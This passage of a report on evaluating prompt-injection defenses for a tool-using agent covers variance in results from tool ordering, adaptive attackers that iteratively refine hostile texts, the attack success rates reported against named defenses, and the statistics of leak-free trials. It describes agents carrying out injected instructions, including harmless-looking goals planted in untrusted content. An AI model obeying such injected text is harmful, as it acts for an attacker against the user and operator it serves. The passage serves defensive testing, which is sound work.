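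Tests with a live model are harder to compare from one version to the next. Bounite and Iklassov changed a random seed that set the order in which the model saw its tools. The seed had no bearing on security, but changing it altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts on Agent Security Bench. Reversing a sorted tool list moved the attack success rate by up to 19 percentage points. A demotion shortens the tool list, so a change in attack success could come partly from the new order rather than from the removed permissions.

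The remedy is to average each version's results over several random orders. With six orders per version, Bounite and Iklassov's test detected a planted difference of three percentage points in all 2,000 simulations. For the agent most affected by order, comparing single runs detected it in only 29.5% of simulations.

The attack rate can also fall because the agent does less. Where they measured the largest effect from a single defense, 69% of the attacks it stopped ended without the agent calling any tool. This is another reason to include harmless tickets in the same test.

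### Attackers who adapt to the defense

A fixed set of attacks can't represent an attacker who learns from each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built such attackers around a loop that writes hostile texts, scores them against the defense, keeps the best and uses the results to write new ones. Two defenses that emphasize the user's real request let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

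Secrecy about the defense gave little protection. One system, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. The automated attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing about this method and in 95% with full knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defense. On a selected set of scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them, and the automated search succeeded in 69%.

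None of the 12 defenses in that paper worked by taking tools away, but Ma and colleagues included some that restrict what an agent can do. Their attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve each injection. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacker raised its success rate from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, but reached only 7.7% against Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, although it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

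Models have become much more resistant since then, so attackers need to be more capable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that less than 1% of the attacks collected in a public red-teaming competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used teams of AI agents that share notes and their best attempts. The teams still found successful injections against four versions of Gemini, tested without the protections that normally surround the model. Every model became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, so a model that resisted last year's attacker may not resist a newer one.

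Their attacks had harmless goals, such as recording someone's vital signs while the agent was booking a tutoring session. A model may refuse a harmful instruction because it recognises the harm, but still obey a harmless one from the same untrusted source. Testers at the support desk could include similar goals, such as looking up a different parcel.

A cleverer injection adds nothing to a test in which a script already controls everything the agent does. Adaptive attacks matter most for the parts of the specification that still depend on judgment: the detector that triggers the demotion, any model that reviews the agent's actions, and the employees who approve them. Skilled attackers should also test the boundary, but they should be given its code and settings so they can look for calls it handles wrongly.

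### What 300 trials without a leak show

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and find no leak. If each trial had a probability p of leaking, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, and an attacker who filed 300 tickets might expect three leaks. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so testers need about 3,000 clean trials to support a limit of 0.1%. Inconclusive runs don't count as trials, so if 60 of the 300 runs crashed, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

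The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote ten hostile tickets and ran each one 30 times, and the wording largely decides whether an attack works, they have closer to ten trials than 300. Ten clean trials are compatible with a leak rate as high as 26%. Repeating an identical call adds even less when the boundary is in ordinary code, because the code normally gives the same answer each time, so 300 different calls are a much better test.

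Even 300 independent trials support the 1% limit only for attacks like the ones the testers tried. More trials with the fixed attacks, however many, would not have revealed PIGuard's weakness against adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defense in an experiment doesn't prove that the defense is robust.

A test report should give the number of different attacks as well as the number of runs, who wrote the attacks, what the writers knew about the defense, and which versions of the model and tools they tested. "No leak in 300 runs of 60 different tickets, written by testers who had read the specification" is more useful to an operator than "0% attack success". If a ticket's wording decides the outcome, repeated runs add no information, and the 60 tickets support an upper limit of about 5% on the attack success rate.
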